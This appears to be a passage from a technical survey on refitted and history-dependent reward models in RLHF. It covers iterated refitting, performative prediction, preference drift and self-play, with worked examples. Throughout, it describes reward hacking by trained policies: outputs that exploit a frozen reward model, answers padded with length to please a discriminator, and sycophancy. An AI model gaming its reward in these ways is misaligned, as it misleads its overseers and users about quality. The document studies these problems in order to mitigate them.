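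*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model frozen and adds penalties that change during training. A second language model checks the policy's outputs for signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what people want. It turns each pattern it finds into a written criterion, and a judge model checks new outputs against the list of criteria. Each new version of the list applies from the next batch on, so an output can lose reward because of what the policy wrote earlier in the run. When a new criterion takes effect depends partly on how long the second model takes.

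### Whether a fixed target lies underneath

All of these rewards depend on history, but they may be successive estimates of one fixed target, the raters' preferences. Suppose those preferences do not change, the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces the preferences exactly. With enough data, the best fit is then the same, up to a constant for each prompt, whichever policy wrote the answers, as long as that policy gives every answer a nonzero probability. As data accumulate, refitting then reduces the error in the estimate, and the dependence on history fades.

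Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, prove a regret bound for an algorithm that refits its reward model each round. The current policy writes one new pair of answers, the reward model is refitted to all pairs so far, and the policy moves to the optimum for the new reward model. Regret is the total shortfall over T rounds between the policies used and the best possible policy. Both the shortfall and the best policy are defined by one fixed true reward, with the KL penalty included. Regret grows at most roughly as √T, so the average shortfall per round is bounded by a quantity that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

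The theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. Its bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the weights. With C = 1, the factor is about 20 when β = 1 and about 163,000 when β = 0.1. The result supports the idea that refitting can converge on a fixed target, but it gives little indication of how many comparisons a language model would need.

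The algorithm also has a term that favours reward models under which some policy could earn a high return. Its purpose is to keep the policy sampling answers it would otherwise neglect, because the policy determines which answers the labellers see. If a few unlucky comparisons make the better of two answers look worse, training lowers its probability. At a probability of 1%, only about 2% of pairs contain both answers, so the evidence that would correct the mistake arrives very slowly. In a simulated test with ten possible answers, averaged over 50 runs, a well-chosen strength for this term led to lower total regret than plain refitting in the long run, but slightly higher regret in the first 100 rounds.

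Refitting corrects the opposite mistake, an overrated answer, sooner, but only after the policy has exploited it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a judge that agrees with the true reward on typical outputs of the original model but overrates a few rare ones. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the judge scores it one point above everything else. A sample of 2,000 labelled outputs has only an 18% chance of containing that answer. With β = 0.1, the closed-form optimal policy multiplies the answer's weight relative to the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the bad answer makes up 69% of the policy's outputs.

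In the paper's experiments on a clinical note-writing task and a controlled test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), recalibrating the judge on the original model's own outputs left reward hacking in place. Recalibrating it on samples chosen to include the outputs it overrated reduced reward hacking. Another round of the ordinary loop would also expose the judge's error, because the samples would come from the new policy, which often gives the bad answer. However, that would require a new batch of labels and another training run.

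### A straight-line reward model

If the reward model cannot represent the raters' preferences, the best fit depends on which outputs the policy produces. No amount of data will make such a model correct, but refitting it can still lead to the right policy, as a small example shows.

Suppose the policy outputs a number x drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, and its only parameter is the mean μ. The true reward is −(x − 2)², so the best output is 2. The average true reward is −(μ − 2)² − 1, which has gradient −2(μ − 2) and peaks at μ = 2.

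The reward model can only be a straight line, a + bx. The developers take a large sample of the policy's outputs, score each one with the true reward, and fit the line by least squares. The slope b is the covariance of x and the reward, divided by the variance of x. When x is normally distributed, this equals the average slope of the true reward curve, so b = −2(μ − 2). A policy trained against this line has expected return a + bμ, whose gradient with respect to μ is b.

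At μ = 0, the fitted line is −5 + 4x. If the developers freeze it there, the gradient is 4 for every μ, so μ grows without limit. The expected return under the line rises from 3 at μ = 2 to 11 at μ = 4 and 35 at μ = 10, while the average true reward falls from −1 to −5 and then −65.

If the developers instead refit the line continuously, its slope at every moment is −2(μ − 2), which equals the gradient of the average true reward. Training therefore increases the average true reward and μ approaches 2, even though the reward model is wrong at every step.

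In practice, some time passes between refits. Let h be the step size multiplied by the number of policy steps per refit. In each round, μ moves by h times the slope measured at the start of the round, so its distance from 2 is multiplied by 1 − 2h.

| h | Distance from 2 multiplied by | μ after each round, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 3, 1.5, 2.25 |
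| 1 | −1 | 4, 0, 4 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 6, −6, 18 |

The policy converges to 2 when h is below 1, though it overshoots if h is above 0.5. At h = 1 it alternates between 0 and 4, and for larger h it diverges. More frequent refitting lowers h, so it can make a diverging run converge at the same step size.

With continuous refitting, expected return is a fixed function of μ. It equals the average true reward, because a least-squares line has the same average as the data it fits. The omitted term is zero because the effects of μ on the slope and intercept cancel. If the developers also shifted the scores to average zero after each refit, expected return would be 0 for every μ, as with GRPO's normalised rewards, but μ would still approach 2.

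The best policy for any one frozen line, however, is infinitely far to the right if μ was below 2 at the last refit, and infinitely far to the left if it was above. When the policy overshoots 2, the next refit moves this optimum to the other side, while the goal stays at 2. A changing reward can therefore work better than a frozen one even when the goal is fixed.

The exact match with the true gradient depends on the form of the reward model and how it is fitted. Sutton and colleagues proved a general version in 2000. An approximation to the value of actions gives the exact policy gradient if it is linear in the derivatives of the policy's log-probability and is fitted by least squares to the current policy's own actions. Here that derivative is x − μ, so a straight line qualifies. A neural reward model for text has no such guarantee. Fitting the line to pairwise choices instead would change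 the size of its slope. By symmetry, the slope would still be positive when μ is below 2 and negative when μ is above 2, so small enough steps would still lead to 2.

Old data can distort the refitted reward model. If h = 1, the policy has just moved from 0 to 4. If the developers then pool equal numbers of samples from both rounds, the samples are symmetric around 2 and the best-fitting line is flat. The policy therefore stays at 4 for that round, where the average true reward is −5. Fitting only the new samples would give a slope of −4, so the reward model depends on the history of the data as well as on the current policy.

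A reward model that could also represent curvature would fit the true curve exactly from either set of samples. Even if it were fitted once at μ = 0 and then frozen, it would lead the policy to 2. For this model, pooling would only reduce label noise. Whether developers should keep old comparisons therefore depends on whether too little data or too simple a reward model is the bigger problem.

### Four rounds with simulated raters

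Wolf and colleagues tested this choice on language models. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter model that they first trained on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model took the place of human raters. Its scores are the gold reward, which stands in for true human preference in the simulation and, by design, never changes.

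Each method ran for four rounds. In each round, the gold reward model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against a newly fitted reward model. Most settings used eight random seeds, and one used four. Plots of the gold score on unseen instructions against KL divergence from the SFT model show how much true quality the policy gains or loses as it moves away from its starting point.

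After a single round, the results resembled the frozen straight line. Beyond a divergence of about 200, the gold score collapsed below zero, although the policy was still training to raise its learned score. When each round restarted from the SFT model, the gold score in the fourth round stayed above zero even at high divergence, however the researchers combined the preference data. The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. At high divergence, the distributions of learned and gold scores moved apart again in every round, even where their averages were close.

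Pooling all comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from all rounds while keeping the total constant did worse, and using only the newest comparisons did slightly worse still. By the fourth round, the pooled data set was four times as large as either of the others. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from having more data, with a smaller contribution from mixing old and new. In terms of the straight-line example, these reward models were limited more by a shortage of comparisons than by being too simple to fit old and new outputs together.

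Combining the reward models helped less than pooling data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or weights of all the models so far did not clearly improve on using only the latest one. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling data by the fourth round.

Restarting from the SFT model in every round was the most reliable choice of starting policy. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its mean gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The comparison run, which combined its data in the same way but restarted from the SFT model, improved in every round. Starting each round from a policy between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the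 seeds that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

This is good evidence of path dependence, since the same gold reward and the same rule for combining data led to very different policies. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the two policies wrote different answers and their reward models therefore trained on different comparisons. Also, when a round starts from an interpolated policy, the KL penalty measures distance from that policy instead of the SFT model. This change of reference probably explains little, because the penalty was weak. With a coefficient of 0.0001, a divergence of 200 lowers the reward by only 0.02 points.

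Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy, meaning the policy's outputs became less varied. The two-answer example shows why this would matter. If p is a logistic function of a single parameter θ, the frozen-reward gradient in θ is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two scores. At p = 0.999, this gradient is 250 times smaller than at p = 0.5, and only about 0.2% of pairs contain both answers. Even a perfectly corrected reward model would then change the policy very slowly.

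If that explanation is right, much of the damage is in the policy's parameters. A policy can get stuck in the same way under a fixed reward, so different outcomes from different starting points do not by themselves show that expected return has changed. The evidence for that change is that the refitted reward models score the same policy differently in different rounds. Restarting from the SFT model keeps the policy from getting stuck this way, but discards what it learned in earlier rounds.

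### Longer answers under a frozen reward

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) compares frozen and refitted rewards more directly. Its reward comes from a discriminator rather than preference pairs. The discriminator is a model that estimates the probability D that an answer is an expert demonstration and not an output of the policy. The policy's reward is log D, so answers that look more like demonstrations earn a higher reward.

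In the two-answer example, a frozen discriminator makes the policy overshoot the demonstrations. Suppose 75% of the demonstrations give the first answer and the policy gives it half the time. An ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs, assigns D = 0.6 to the first answer and 0.33 to the second. If it stays frozen, the first answer always earns more, and training pushes the policy to p = 1. If the discriminator keeps refitting, the first answer's advantage shrinks as the policy uses it more. At p = 0.75, both answers have D = 0.5, so the reward no longer favors either one.

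With ideal, instant refitting, this reward is current-dependent, and the policy follows the frozen-reward gradient instead of the full one. Both gradients lead to the same policy here, because expected return is also highest at p = 0.75 when it includes the discriminator's response.

The real discriminator was deliberately simple. It took only eight numbers as input for each answer, including another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, the mix of topics, and the length. Its formula used these numbers, their squares and their products. For the policy, the researchers first fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1 for adults and children. They then trained it further in two separate runs, one with the discriminator frozen and one with the discriminator regularly refitted on recent outputs.

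Under the frozen discriminator, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532, because the discriminator's formula had positive coefficients on both length and squared length. By the end, it scored a random policy answer as more expert-like than a random demonstration in about 92% of comparisons. With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the discriminator could barely distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrations.

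A separate model judged answers to 400 new prompts for each audience, comparing them with those of the original model before any fine-tuning. Without ties, the win rates were:

| Training | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning, length included | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After fine-tuning, length left out | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| No fine-tuning, length included | 67.0% | 72.1% |
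| No fine-tuning, length left out | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone reached 79.0%, so training against the frozen discriminator with length in the reward formula made the model much worse. Refitting fixed this, and removing length from the formula worked almost as well. Without length, the small differences between frozen and refitted rewards are within the margin of error. Refitting mattered because the policy could exploit the length term.

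The study also tested a frozen reward with no discriminator, which was the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Training on this reward after fine-tuning reached 73.8%, lower than fine-tuning alone. On a second model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the order was reversed, with the plain average reaching 75.9% and the refitted discriminator 61.8%. Refitting therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy, even if it stops a particular exploit. The study also relied on a single judge model, which may favour certain styles or lengths, and the reported margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

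Wiliński and colleagues saw no instability from refitting, but *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), a study of musical accompaniment, reports that it can be a problem. The researchers trained a discriminator alongside the policy to tell real music from the policy's music. If the discriminator improves too quickly, the policy no longer gets a useful gradient, and the changing reward also makes training less stable. They therefore updated the discriminator only once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps.

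Two-timescale theory requires the opposite, a reward state that moves much faster than the policy, but it does not guarantee a gradient that is useful for learning. A discriminator that separates the two kinds of music perfectly may track the policy closely and still provide no information about how to improve it.

### Refitting after every batch

Asghari and colleagues refitted the reward model nearly as often as is practical. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters and simulated human choices with a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each batch of 64 prompts, their online algorithm collected one choice per prompt, updated the reward model once and then updated the policy twice.

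They report that earlier online methods improve for a number of batches and then "tank", or drop sharply in performance. Their solution adds a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the number that weights each answer in the policy update. This gave better results than going back to a policy saved before the collapse or delaying the collapse with a lower learning rate.

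That number is the reward model's probability that the answer beats a second answer from the same policy, minus one half. If the probability is 0.7, the first answer gets a weight of 0.2 and the second gets −0.2. Adding a constant of 0.01 to both would change these to 0.21 and −0.19. When answers are drawn at random from the current policy, adding a constant doesn't change the expected update, for the same reason that shifting all the scores doesn't. But the algorithm also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen sampled answers, and the constant may not cancel out for those.

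The nudge leaves the reward model and its schedule unchanged, which suggests that the collapse came more from how the scores were used to train the policy than from changes in the reward. This evidence is only indirect, because Asghari and colleagues do not derive why the nudge works.

With the nudge, periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF with the same number of choices, even though the researchers picked the best saved policy from each offline run. The most efficient version needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. That version also requested labels for the pairs about which its reward model was most uncertain, so the tenfold gain is not due to refitting alone. A projected thousandfold gain at one million choices is extrapolated from the fitted curves.

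The researchers measured this progress by the policy's win rate against the original model, with the simulated rater as judge. Neither the original model nor the rater changes during training, so this win rate is a fixed function of the policy's parameters. The weights in the policy update could not have been used to measure progress, because for randomly drawn pairs they average zero before the nudge.

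## Where repeated refitting settles, and whether that is the best point

The experiments on refitting used simulated raters whose preferences stayed fixed, but real raters' preferences may change. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers every day can come to expect its style, in which case the policy has changed the preferences that will train its successor. Refitting then has no fixed target, but the loop can still settle at a policy that is best for the raters whose preferences it has shaped.

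Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the theory of such loops for models that make predictions. One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes those applicants more likely to default. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that result from using the model with parameters θ, and the performative risk of θ is its average loss on those data. They assume the map is fixed, so using the same model at two different times produces the same data. If loss is negative reward, the map corresponds to the rule g, and the performative risk is −F(θ, g(θ)). The theory is therefore about current-dependent rewards.

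A stable point is a policy that is optimal for the reward state it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It can differ from the performative optimum, the policy with the highest F(θ, g(θ)). Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin example, simplified here. A forecaster announces a probability f of heads, which changes the coin's real chance of heads to 0.6 + 0.2f. The loss is the squared difference between f and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. At f = 0.75 the chance of heads is also 0.75, so the forecast is accurate and retraining would not change it. Its average loss is 0.1875. At f = 0.83 the chance of heads is only 0.77, so the forecast is too high. But a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, and the average loss falls to 0.1833, the lowest possible, which makes this forecast the performative optimum.

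A stable point is also easier to recognise than a performative optimum, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A stable point can be checked by retraining the model once on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes, whereas confirming a performative optimum requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that model would itself produce.

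### When retraining converges

In repeated retraining, the developers find the best model for the data that the last model produced, put it to use, collect new data and start again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges under three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss changes by at most M for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- **Strong convexity.** As a function of the parameters, the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least k. Every data set then has exactly one best model.
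- **Bounded sensitivity.** Changing the parameters by one unit changes the data by at most ε. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

If ε is below k/M, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εM/k, which is less than 1. There is then only one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any start. The bound holds because a change in the model shifts the data, the shifted data change the gradient by at most εM per unit of change in the model, and the curvature k limits how far that gradient change can move the best model. Taking one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully also converges, under a somewhat stricter limit on ε.

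Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of these conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however small ε is. This matters for reinforcement learning because expected return is linear in each action's probability. In the earlier example, the first answer's reward is 1 − p and the second's is 0.2. The stable point is p = 0.8, where both rewards are 0.2. But if the policy starts at p = 0, the first answer's reward is 1, so full retraining moves the policy to p = 1. The first answer's reward is then 0, so the next round moves the policy back to p = 0, and it alternates forever.

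A penalty of (p − 0.5)² adds the missing curvature. With this penalty, the best policy for the current scores is 0.5 + (0.8 − p)/2. Starting from p = 0, retraining gives 0.9, 0.45, 0.675 and 0.5625, and converges to 0.6, which differs from the stable point of the original problem.

A second theorem shows that if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/k of every performative optimum. Stable points and performative optima are therefore close when the data respond only weakly to the model.

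### Raters who become generous

Suppose that a policy's outputs x follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and that the raters have adapted to a policy with mean m. Their ideal output has moved to 0.5m, and they have also become more generous overall by 0.5m. An output x then earns

−(x − 0.5m)² + 0.5m

and the policy's expected return is

F(μ, m) = −(μ − 0.5m)² − 1 + 0.5m

where the −1 comes from the variance of the outputs.

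For given raters, the best policy is μ = 0.5m, so each round of retraining halves μ, for instance from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.5. The policy settles at μ = 0, where its expected return is −1. The convergence theorem gives the same rate, εM/k = 0.5, because the ideal moves by 0.5 per unit of μ (ε = 0.5) and M and k are both 2. This calculation can leave out the generosity, which does not affect which policy is best for given raters.

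If the raters adapt fully to whatever policy is in use, then m = μ and the expected return is −0.25μ² + 0.5μ − 1. This peaks at μ = 1, where it is −0.75.

| μ | Raters' ideal | Cost of missing the ideal | Generosity | Expected return, with −1 for variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stable point) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 (performative optimum) | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

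The policy at μ = 1 is further from its raters' ideal than the policy at μ = 0 is from its own, and it scores higher only because raters who have adapted to μ = 1 give every output an extra 0.5. That bonus would cancel if the same raters judged both policies. Raters who have adapted to μ = 0 prefer the policy at μ = 0 by 1 point, raters who have adapted to μ = 1 are indifferent, and raters in between don't prefer the policy at μ = 1 either. Its higher score is therefore no evidence that it is the better policy.

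Developers would see this gain in star ratings on a fixed scale, but not in a reward model fitted to preference pairs, because generosity raises both scores in a pair equally.

The distance theorem is of little use here. With μ kept between −1 and 1, and the data described by m, both L and k are 2 and ε is 1, so the bound is 2. That is the whole width of the interval, while the true distance is 1. A small change to the example makes the stable point the worst policy. If generosity grew as 0.5m² instead of 0.5m, retraining would still settle at μ = 0, but the expected return would be 0.25μ² − 1, which is lowest at 0. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the performative risk can be concave in this way even when every condition for convergence holds. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore identifies extra conditions on the loss and on the data's response under which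 the performative risk is convex, and gives algorithms that minimise it directly.

In other cases the performative optimum is a real improvement. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with one state and two actions. If the policy plays action a with probability θ, then a earns 0.5 − εθ and b earns 0.5 + εθ. Action b earns more whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy always plays b and earns 0.5 per step. A policy with θ = 1/4 earns 0.5 + ε/8. It accepts a lower reward when it plays a in order to raise the reward for b, as a farmer may leave a field fallow now and then to raise its yield. The mathematics would be the same if playing a only made a rater more generous, so deciding which optimum is worth having requires knowing what the reward measures.

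### Which assumptions neural policies break

Strong convexity fails for neural networks. A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, but swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, gives different weights with exactly the same behaviour, so the best weights are not unique. One could state the theorem for the policy's probabilities instead of its weights, and a KL penalty would then supply curvature. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a variant of the theory in which the data depend only on what the model does. That suits RLHF better, since raters see only the model's answers. But training still changes the weights, and it may not reach the best policy for the current reward.

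Bounded sensitivity is also in doubt. Wolf and colleagues apply the theorem to iterated RLHF, treating the reward model as the predictor and the outputs of the policy trained against it as the data. A reward model is then stable if refitting it after the policy has optimised against it leaves it unchanged. They conclude that the theorem does not guarantee convergence, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy.

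The two-answer example shows how much this depends on the KL penalty. With an even-odds reference, the best p is a logistic function of the score difference divided by β. When the scores are equal, its slope is 1/(4β), or 0.25 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 0.1. With Wolf and colleagues' coefficient of 0.0001, the slope is 2,500, and a change of 0.001 in the score difference moves the best p from 0.5 to above 0.9999. Stopping training early makes the policy less sensitive because it doesn't reach the optimum.

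The theorem also assumes unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues prove a version for finite samples, but the number of samples needed in each round grows exponentially with the data's dimension. If the sensitivity times the desired accuracy is 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the number by ten, so the result gives no usable guarantee for text. For language models, the theory is more useful for identifying what helps a loop settle, such as a stronger penalty or raters who react less, than for proving that a given loop will.

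### Stable and optimal policies in reinforcement learning

In longer tasks, a policy can change the environment's transition probabilities as well as its rewards. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* extends the theory to this case for environments with finitely many states and actions. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. For a fixed environment, expected return is a linear function of this list, so retraining can alternate forever, as in the two-answer example. To add curvature, the paper subtracts λ/2 times the sum of the squared entries from the expected return.

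Its main theorem says that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised return if

λ > 12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the occupancy measure. The paper also proves convergence for single gradient steps and for finite samples, under further conditions.

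The threshold can be very high. With ten states, two actions each, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transitions that do not respond at all, λ has to exceed about 76,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted return is at most 10, but the penalty is at least 190,000 for every policy. The theorem then guarantees convergence only to a policy that mostly spreads its visits evenly and hardly depends on the reward. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a much smaller penalty may work in practice.

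Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim at the performative optimum instead. They note that earlier work in this setting had settled for stable policies. Their algorithm estimates the full gradient without differentiating the environment's response. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a random direction in which to change the action probabilities.
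2. It tries the policy with a small step in that direction and with an equal step the opposite way, and measures each policy's return in the environment that this policy produces.
3. It estimates the slope from the difference between the two returns, and averages over many directions to estimate the gradient.
4. It moves the policy part of the way towards the actions that the gradient favours most.

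With the generous raters, steps of 0.1 on either side of μ = 0 give returns of −0.9525 at μ = 0.1 and −1.0525 at μ = −0.1. The estimated slope is 0.5, so the algorithm would move from the stable point toward μ = 1. Ordinary retraining misses this gain, which a method that seeks the performative optimum is designed to find.

Chen and Huang's guarantee requires rewards and transitions to respond to the policy smoothly and within limits, and every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum frequency. They also add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour. Unless this bonus outweighs the environment's response, the algorithm may stop at a policy that is only approximately optimal. The optimum it finds maximises the return with the bonus included.

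The number of policy evaluations grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many. That may be feasible in a simulator. With human raters, each evaluation would mean introducing a slightly different policy, waiting for people to get used to it and then measuring their scores.

### Preferences that follow the model slowly

When raters take time to adapt, the reward depends on history. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this the stateful version of performative prediction, where the next data distribution depends on both the current model and the last distribution. If the distribution always settles in the same place when a given model stays in use, then a rule g still exists for the long run, and stable points and optima keep their meaning under it.

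A delay can slow convergence without changing the endpoint. Suppose the generous raters close only 10% of the gap between m and μ each round, while retraining still sets μ to 0.5m. Then m shrinks by 5% per round instead of 50%, and halving it takes about fourteen rounds instead of one.

With several stable points, however, the outcome can depend on the starting position. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that trains on its own outputs after users have picked their favourites. Each output has a list of features, and users favour outputs whose features match their current preferences. After every round, the preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs. When users choose from very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by the exponential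 of its scaled reward. This update has the same form as the closed-form optimum of RLHF with the previous round's policy as the reference.

If the model trains only on these selected outputs, every possible output has a stable point where the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it exactly. An output will take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the preferences, provided no other output has the same features. All of these outcomes earn the maximum reward of 1, so they are all performative optima as well as stable points, and they can't be ranked by reward.

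Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference source leaves a single equilibrium, which the system reaches from any start. Wei and colleagues tested an image generator, starting with users who liked aeroplanes in one case and cats in the other. Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the images in twenty rounds in the first case, and cats came to dominate in the second. With 90% reference data, all ten image classes stayed near equal shares in both cases.

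This experiment tests the drift in preferences only weakly. Users' preferences moved 1% of the way towards the model per round, so after twenty rounds they were still about 82% original. Fixed preferences would probably have caused much the same collapse, though the researchers report similar lock-in at other rates of drift. The stability they observed is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain it, because at the strength of preference they used, the theorem's limit on selected outputs is less than one part in ten billion of the training data, and the experiment used 10%.

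### Preferences that change for outside reasons

Preferences can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as news, fashion or a different group of raters. There is then no rule g(θ), so the notions of stable point and performative optimum do not apply, and a learner can at most track the changing preferences. To tell this case from the others, one can compare raters who have used the model with raters who have not. If both groups' preferences change in the same way, the policy is probably not the cause.

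Dynamic regret, a natural measure of tracking, sums the gap between the policy's return and that of the best policy at each moment of the run. Ordinary regret compares the policy with one fixed alternative throughout. Suppose two answers earn 1 and 0 per round for 100 rounds, then swap scores for another 100. Every fixed policy earns 100 in total, so a policy that always gives the first answer has no ordinary regret, but its dynamic regret is 100. A policy that switches ten rounds after the swap earns 190 and has a dynamic regret of 10.

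When tracking a moving ideal, averaging in older data reduces noise but increases lag. Suppose the raters' ideal moves by 0.01 per round, and each round provides one measurement of it with a standard error of 1. Averaging the last five measurements gives an estimate that lags by 0.02 and has a standard error of 0.45. Averaging the last hundred cuts the standard error to 0.1 but raises the lag to about 0.5. The best window is about 27 rounds, and faster drift would make it shorter. Pooling all comparisons worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but the gold reward in those experiments never changed.

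Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, build this compromise into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair is dated, and its weight in the loss shrinks by a constant factor with each time step. With a factor of 0.95, a pair that is 50 steps old counts about 8% as much as a new one. Because the policy trains once on stored pairs, the researchers measure regret only at the final date instead of summing it over the run.

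Their bound on this final regret applies to a simple class of policies and scales roughly as √B · n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs and B limits how far the best parameters move over the whole period. For a fixed B, halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four in standard results for fixed preferences. If preferences keep drifting at a steady speed while data arrive at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The bound shrinks only if B grows more slowly than √n.

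The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B and simulated drift by switching from one reward model's labels to another's partway through the data. When most labels changed and the switch came late, the weighted method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than DPO with equal weights. When the two reward models agreed on at least 30% of the pairs, the methods did about equally well. In another test, where opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, accuracy was above 60% with weighting and around 55% without.

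For a third data set, the researchers set the weights using the known date of the switch. Developers would not normally know that date, so part of the advantage on this data set may come from having it. In a separate simulation with a small synthetic model, however, final accuracy stayed about the same for weighting factors from 0.5 to 0.9, which suggests that the factor need not be exact.

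## Self-play against the current policy

In self-play against the current policy, the opponent is an exact copy of the learner, so the reward state is ψ = θ, and restoring an old policy also restores its old opponent. Expected return is therefore a fixed function of θ, though it has the same value for every θ. If raters' preferences drift for outside reasons, by contrast, expected return also depends on the date.

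Let φ(v, w) be the average payoff of a policy with parameters v against one with parameters w. A zero-sum game is symmetric if swapping the players swaps their payoffs, so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). Chess is symmetric if the players draw lots for White. Setting w = v gives φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so the average payoff against a copy is zero. If a win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, the win rate against a copy is one half, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster.

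In self-play, the policy's expected return is constant, so its gradient is zero and the frozen-reward gradient and the omitted term always cancel. Training follows only the frozen-reward gradient, which usually isn't zero, so the policy changes even though its expected return cannot rise.

### A better answer and a worse one

Suppose answer A always beats answer B, and identical answers tie. The learner gives A with probability p and its opponent gives A with probability q. The learner's win rate is

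p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

The derivative with respect to p is +½ when q is held fixed, which is the frozen-reward gradient. But the opponent is a copy of the current policy, so q rises with p. This contributes −½, a term the frozen-reward gradient omits, and brings the total derivative to zero.

| p | Reward for A | Reward for B | Win rate against a copy | Win rate against the policy at p = 0.1 |
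|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Training moves p to 1. As p rises, the reward for A falls because A is matched against itself more often, and the reward for B falls by the same amount. The update depends on the gap between the two rewards, which stays at 0.5. Only the last column, where the opponent is fixed, shows progress.

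All policies have the same expected return here, so each is a performative optimum, but only p = 1 is a stable point. In self-play generally, a stable point is a policy that is a best response to itself, so two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium.

### When the update climbs a skill score

In the example, the payoff is the difference between two numbers, one for each player. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive, in a stricter sense than the one used earlier, if its payoff has this form:

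φ(v, w) = h(v) − h(w)

The function h is a skill score, equal to p/2 in the two-answer case. The frozen-reward gradient is ∇h(v) whoever the opponent is, so self-play performs gradient ascent on h, a fixed function that isn't the expected return. Training against one fixed opponent would work just as well in such a game.

Win probabilities are seldom a simple difference in skill. The Elo system for rating chess players passes the difference through an S-shaped curve, σ(h(v) − h(w)), as the Bradley–Terry formula does for answers. The frozen-reward gradient is then ∇h(v) times the slope of the curve. Against a copy, the difference is zero and the slope is 0.25, so the self-play update is the gradient of h/4. Against a fixed opponent whose skill h is 5 lower, the slope is about 0.0066, which makes the gradient about 38 times smaller. The gradient still points toward higher skill, but the learner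 wins nearly every game whatever it does, so it gets little information from the results. Balduzzi and colleagues give this as the reason self-play suits games of this kind.

### A game in which the update only rotates

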